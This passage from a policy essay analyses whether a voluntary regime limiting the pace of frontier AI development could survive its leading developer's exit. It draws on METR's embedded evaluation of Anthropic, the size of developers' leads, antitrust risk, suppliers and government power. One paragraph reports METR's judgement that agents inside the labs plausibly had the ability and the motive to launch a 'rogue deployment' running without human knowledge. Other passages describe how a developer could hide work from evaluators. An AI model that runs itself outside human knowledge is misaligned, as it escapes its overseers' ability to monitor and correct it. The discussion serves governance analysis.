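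Much of this dispute is about how hard alignment is. If careful companies can solve it with another year or two, a leader that gives up six weeks on one occasion and two on another makes a real contribution. If it takes a decade, no single developer can give up enough time, however good its intentions, and its departure from a voluntary scheme would matter less than the lack of a binding one. Neither side can prove its estimate. But the objection to self-regulation holds in both cases, because a company that sets its own limit can also raise it, as Anthropic did in February.

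### Whether outsiders would notice a quiet exit

Embedded evaluators are supposed to catch a company that falsely claims to be holding back. The best evidence of how well they might do this comes from METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The work began a month before Amodei's pledge on embedded evaluators, so it didn't result from the pledge.

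METR's access was unusually broad. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it covered, which includes data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used for each, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI accounted for most of the speed-up.

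Mowshowitz explains that someone looking only at released models could conclude that there was one big jump in the spring of 2026 and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration became clear only when METR added models that Anthropic hadn't released. A company that stopped releasing models but kept developing them could therefore seem to be slowing down.

The measurement was rough even from inside. Bot Mutiny gives METR's main estimate from test scores as 1.9 times the old rate, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9. If the companies had agreed to go no faster than twice the old rate, METR couldn't have told from these scores whether Anthropic was complying. With a limit of 1.2 times, the main estimate would have shown a breach, but Anthropic could have cited the analysis that gave 1.1.

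The public also had to take much of the finding on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could have helped other developers go faster. This worry is reasonable and probably unavoidable, since the data that would prove a company is keeping to a speed limit also describe how it trains its models. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR's contract for an earlier test was weaker in this respect. Anthropic could review and edit the summary of METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, although METR approved the final text (METR, 2026).

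Such access can reveal differences between a developer's public and private statements. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. Anthropic's public statement wasn't false, but it gave a more reassuring picture than the private version.

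The same episode gives a rough idea of how long detection takes. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. If METR's suspicion was right, almost four months passed before the public heard of it. Leading developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a rival that was holding back could have lost most of its position by then.

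Anthropic was also cooperating with METR: it had invited METR in, answered its questions and shared a private report that contradicted the tone of the public one. A developer that meant to leave the regime quietly could give evaluators less access, choose what they saw, or move the work to a project they didn't know about. It could also end their access altogether, but its rivals would notice at once.

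## Where AI developers differ from dominant states

Hegemonic stability theory is based mostly on states that led for decades and had no authority above them. An AI developer may lead for only a few weeks, and governments can give it orders. Some of these differences would make a safety regime more likely to survive its leader's exit, and others would make it less likely.

### A lead of weeks or months

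On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests. Within eight days OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) lists both at the top of the index. The gaps were also small in the previous round of releases, and *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) breaks them down by subject. The table compares those gaps with the longer lags that Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* for open-weight models, which anyone can download.

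| Measure | Ahead | Behind | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch index, all subjects | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), 166 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic), 164 | 2 points |
| Epoch index, software engineering | Claude Fable 5.1, 167 | GPT-6 Astra, 164 | 3 points |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index, 3 December | Claude Fable 5.2, 368 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese, open), 337 | 93 days |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index, 3 December | Claude Fable 5.2, 368 | Amazon Ergo (American, open), 323 | 177 days |

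Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that open models trailed closed ones by an average of eight points on Epoch's index, or about four months. At that rate, a two-point lead equals about a month.

Which developer leads also depends on the field. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, such as chip design and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. AI research depends directly on software skills, so the company whose model scores highest overall may not be the one whose exit its rivals should fear most.

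No developer is therefore a hegemon. The United States government, with its legal authority over most of the leading developers, comes much closer.

The lack of a dominant developer makes a provision regime more likely to survive its leader's exit, since several other companies can do nearly everything the leader did. It helps a restraint regime less, because three or four companies are each close enough to the front to start a race by leaving. But, as in Carvalho and colleagues' model, each also has a reason to stay, because a rival may soon overtake it.

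All these rankings leave out unreleased models. METR (2026) recorded its observations of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. The summary appeared almost seven weeks later, so anyone who ranked the companies by their public models in the meantime left out a model that METR had already tested.

### How far behind China is

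The strongest Chinese models are mostly open-weight, so many estimates of China's lag are estimates of the lag between open and closed models. Raschka measures each open model's lag from the day a closed model first reached its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, because 29 days had passed without a better open model. Mozilla estimated the lag at about four months in September, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* presents that figure as China's lag. In October, Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

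Anthropic's latest delay, of six weeks, is nearly half of American companies' 93-day lead over Chinese developers. American companies could jointly pause for six weeks only twice before a Chinese developer caught up, unless it slowed down too.

The gap between open and closed models may also be shrinking. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. It estimated that this length doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, while closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. The trends may well not continue, because AI is now speeding up research inside the leading companies. But a restraint regime limited to today's American leaders could lose its purpose within a few years even if none of them left.

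An open-weight developer can also do irreversible damage, because even if it later rejoins the regime and restores its safeguards, it can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

### Few enough to watch

Five companies form only ten pairs of rivals that need to trust each other, compared with about 18,000 pairs among 190 states, so one nonprofit can inspect much of the AI field. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the nonprofit examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run by themselves without any human knowing. It's hard to imagine one of the companies learning this about the other three.

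Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, they would verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures including how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides up its computing power. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also promised to admit embedded evaluators, and that Amodei's proposal would give such evaluators offices, badges and company laptops.

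Evaluators also need to know what to count. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to limit the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power and may use 30 for this purpose. If it uses 60 but passes off half of that as product development, it will appear to comply. Westover and Sheffield therefore prefer a definition that counts too much to one that counts too little. The simplest robust rule would count everything an AI company does, but then safety research would also use up the allowance.

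Because there are so few frontier developers, a quiet exit is easier to detect but an open one is more damaging. If one of 190 states leaves a treaty, inspectors can still visit the other 189, but if one of four frontier developers leaves, they lose access to a quarter of the field and possibly to the strongest models. They also lose a point of comparison, which they need because the evidence is hard to interpret. METR writes that much of the confidential evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain.

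Rivals that won't show each other their systems might accept an inspector from a third country. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) argues that the United States and China can't credibly verify each other's AI capabilities, and that this gives countries such as South Korea, Singapore and India an opening to mediate and certify. Such a certifier could keep working after the leading developer left the regime, but it couldn't force that developer to give it access.

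### A company that wants to leave

If the law allows it, a government can order a company to admit inspectors, pay a fine or stop training a model, or even take the company over. Nobody could order the United States to keep exchanging dollars for gold. An AI safety regime should therefore be more likely to survive its leading developer's wish to leave, because the developer may not be able to act on it.

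Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect governments to use more of this power as AI becomes important to their armies and economies. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that believes the present course is likely to end in human extinction, and they favour an international halt. One alternative they describe is a US national project, in which the American government races to develop advanced AI and control it worldwide. If that project absorbed the leading developer, the company could no longer leave a safety regime by itself. The government could still withdraw it, which would make the comparison with a hegemon almost exact.

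Companies can resist regulation by threatening to move abroad. Tran cites a 2022 survey in which 16 per cent of AI startups had considered halting AI development or relocating because of the European Union's planned AI Act. Their answers did not commit them to anything, and startups could move much more easily than a frontier developer, which depends on huge data centres and thousands of staff.

Lobbying costs a developer less than moving to another jurisdiction. According to Tran, early drafts of the AI Act had strict requirements for explaining high-risk systems, but the final text allows disclosure only when "strictly necessary", a term it leaves undefined, and companies can easily claim that information is a trade secret. A developer that can soften the rules in this way has less reason to leave. Companies also lobby for rules. In a September statement quoted by ABC News, OpenAI supported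 a federal framework with common testing requirements, clear rules for reporting incidents and shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement.

A government may also want its companies to race. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reported in September that President Trump had called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy" and that his administration wanted American laboratories to outpace China's. Trump signed the White House accord about two weeks after rejecting the calls for regulation, but the accord doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

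### Leaving with and without the government's support

Suppose that five American developers keep to a speed limit, and that leaving would be worth 5 a month to the strongest of them.

If the American government supports its exit, the company faces no penalty at home. Foreign governments can fine it or restrict its sales, but it still gains by leaving unless these penalties cost it more than 5 a month. If they cost it 3 a month, for example, it gains 2. The other four developers then see that the company gains by leaving, while they lose customers for as long as they stay. Their own government may press them to leave, much as American officials pressed the banks to leave their climate alliance. China is unlikely to hold its developers back while America's race ahead. The speed limit would probably collapse within months, though shared testing could continue, as it did after the United States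 stopped leading the network of institutes.

If the company leaves against its government's wishes, the outcome depends on how quickly the government can act. Suppose the government can impose a penalty worth 60. If that takes four months, the company has gained only 20 and would have done better to stay. If it takes two years, which is less than the European Union took to fine X, the company has gained 120, twice the penalty, and is better off for having left. A government that has to pass a law first, or defend its order in court, could take that long.

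The remaining developers would have good reason to wait if they expected the government to bring the departing company back soon. In the earlier restraint example, they lost 3 a round without the leader and gained 18 with it, so one round of restored cooperation would more than make up for several rounds of waiting. A restraint regime could therefore survive this kind of exit if the government already had the power to stop the company when it left. The company would still keep whatever its researchers had learned while it was outside the regime.

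Governments are often divided. A U.S. state could sue a developer while the president praised it, or a new Congress could reverse the policy. Huamani notes that several Democratic leaders had called for sweeping regulation while Republicans largely shared Trump's position. A developer that left with the government's support might therefore lose that support at the next election, but elections are two or four years apart, much longer than the month that a developer's lead lasts.

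### Why rivals may not simply agree to slow down

Antitrust law poses a problem for AI companies that want to agree on a slower pace, even if their reason is safety. If a town's two bakeries agree to bake fewer loaves, their customers pay more, and the agreement is usually illegal, although either bakery may bake less on its own. An agreement not to improve the bread would harm customers in much the same way. States don't have this problem, since no law stops them from negotiating limits on their own weapons or trade.

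On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, hoping to represent paying subscribers across the country. According to Huamani, they argue that the companies made an illegal agreement that began with July's *Pacing the Frontier* statement and was largely made on 12 September, when Amodei published his first essay and the heads of the other three publicly agreed with him. They say a slower pace would give subscribers less for their money. They do not object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

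A few public statements are fairly weak evidence, because American courts generally want proof that rivals agreed on something, not just that they said similar things. None of the companies had named a speed or a date. But an effective speed limit would have to specify a speed, which would give the next plaintiffs a much stronger case.

Meta wasn't among the defendants. ABC News reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had pushed back against a coordinated slowdown. Antitrust risk falls mainly on the companies that take part, so a leading developer reduces its own risk by leaving.

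Amodei had expected this difficulty, and in the essay he asked the American government to mediate talks between the companies or at least to permit them through a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start work. They may both be right, since comparing test methods is probably much safer legally than agreeing on a speed of development.

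The waiver has little political support. The Republican senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies, because they could collude and stifle competition. In November 2026, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reported in *AI & Antitrust* that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question also opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would be easier to obtain than a law, and regulators could keep it narrow. But it wouldn't stop customers from suing, as the four subscribers did.

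A law requiring every developer to slow down would avoid most of the problem, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with each other. Pachocki's proposal is also intended to avoid it. According to Kaplan, each laboratory would adopt the common limits individually. But the insurers in the net-zero alliance also made their commitments individually, and that didn't reassure them enough to stay.

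Antitrust law makes a developer-led regime less likely to survive its leader's exit because the remaining members can't easily renegotiate. When the United States left the Trans-Pacific Partnership, the other eleven countries met and rewrote the agreement. Four AI companies that met to set a new limit on the speed of development could be taken to court. Their legal risk might be lower without the leader, though, because they would hold a smaller share of the market. Munich Re considered its legal risk low in an alliance whose members held a smaller share.

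### Suppliers, insurers and investors

If no developer can enforce a regime, the companies that developers depend on might be able to.

Chip makers look like the best candidates. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, and Barnett and Scher point out that training a frontier model takes many thousands of them. But a chip maker that refused to supply the leading developer would lose one of its biggest customers. It also couldn't switch off the chips it had already sold. If a developer had 100,000 chips and planned to have 200,000 within a year, a boycott would block the additional chips but leave it with the original 100,000. A boycott would also affect Google less, because Google designs its own chips. Better algorithms make a boycott less effective still. Kaplan reports that algorithmic progress has recently contributed most to the growth in capabilities, although he still considers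 computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

Cloud providers could act faster, because they can cut off a customer from the machines it rents. But the largest providers also build AI models. Amazon, for example, released the weights of Ergo on 1 December, according to Raschka. If Amazon cut off another developer for breaking a speed limit, that developer could plausibly accuse it of sabotaging a competitor.

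Insurers helped keep nuclear operators in INPO. They could do the same for AI if the law required developers to insure against large accidents and insurers refused to cover companies outside the regime. This would work better for moderate accidents than for the worst ones. No insurer could pay for a global catastrophe, so premiums wouldn't reflect the full risk.

Investors have more mixed interests. The leading developer's shareholders profit from its lead, so they are unlikely to punish it for leaving an agreement that limits the speed of AI development. A pension fund might object, because it owns shares in thousands of companies and has more to lose from a disaster. But the asset managers' climate alliance suspended its activities within days of losing BlackRock, which suggests that investors find it just as hard to act together.

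Suppliers that jointly refused to serve a developer might also face antitrust claims. A government could solve this by ordering them to refuse. Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI work, partly through controls on specialised chips. A few suppliers are easier to control than thousands, so concentration among suppliers would help a regime outlast its leading developer, but only if the governments with power over those suppliers supported it. Without government pressure, the suppliers probably wouldn't enforce a regime against their best customers.

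### A leader that pulls out of reach

A developer that leaves an agreement limiting the pace of AI development might keep accelerating, because each new model can help its researchers build the next. By contrast, ending the dollar's link to gold didn't make the American economy grow faster every year.

METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives a rough idea of how large this effect could be. Participants were randomly assigned to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and had eight hours of active work to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. This was a single task of a kind that suits AI well, and research as a whole would speed up by less. If half of a company's research went 1.8 times as fast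 and the rest didn't change, the total would go about 1.3 times as fast.

Suppose a leader with exclusive use of such a model starts two months ahead of its rivals and works 1.3 times as fast. After a year, it would be about five and a half months ahead, measured at the rivals' normal speed. If the rivals also kept to a limit of half that speed, it would be nearly a year ahead. Most of their possible responses, such as a lawsuit, a new law or a new agreement, could easily take a year.

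The rivals might not know how far ahead the leader was. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. But by late 2026 there was no sign that a model could do all of AI research by itself. METR thought it unlikely, though it wasn't certain, that Mythos 5.2 could do so. Hong tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

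The companies and countries that stay in the regime still face the risks created by the leader that left. This is also true of climate agreements, but dangerous AI could cause harm much sooner. Suppose the yearly chance of an AI disaster without a regime is 10 per cent. The leader's models account for 6 percentage points and those of four followers for 1 point each. If a regime halves each company's share, the total falls to 5 per cent. If the leader then leaves and returns to its old level of risk, the total rises to 8 per cent. The followers still reduce the risk, but they bear the same burden as before for two fifths of the benefit, and the leader's share could keep growing as its models improve.

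The remaining countries may therefore try to stop the leader by force. Barnett and Scher describe a situation in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects, and fear of sabotage keeps progress slow. This doesn't require an agreement, so it could limit a developer that had left one with its government's support. But countries must be able to see and reach each other's projects, which is easier while training needs thousands of chips than it would be if it needed only a few. Barnett and Scher doubt the situation would be stable and rate its risk of war as high.
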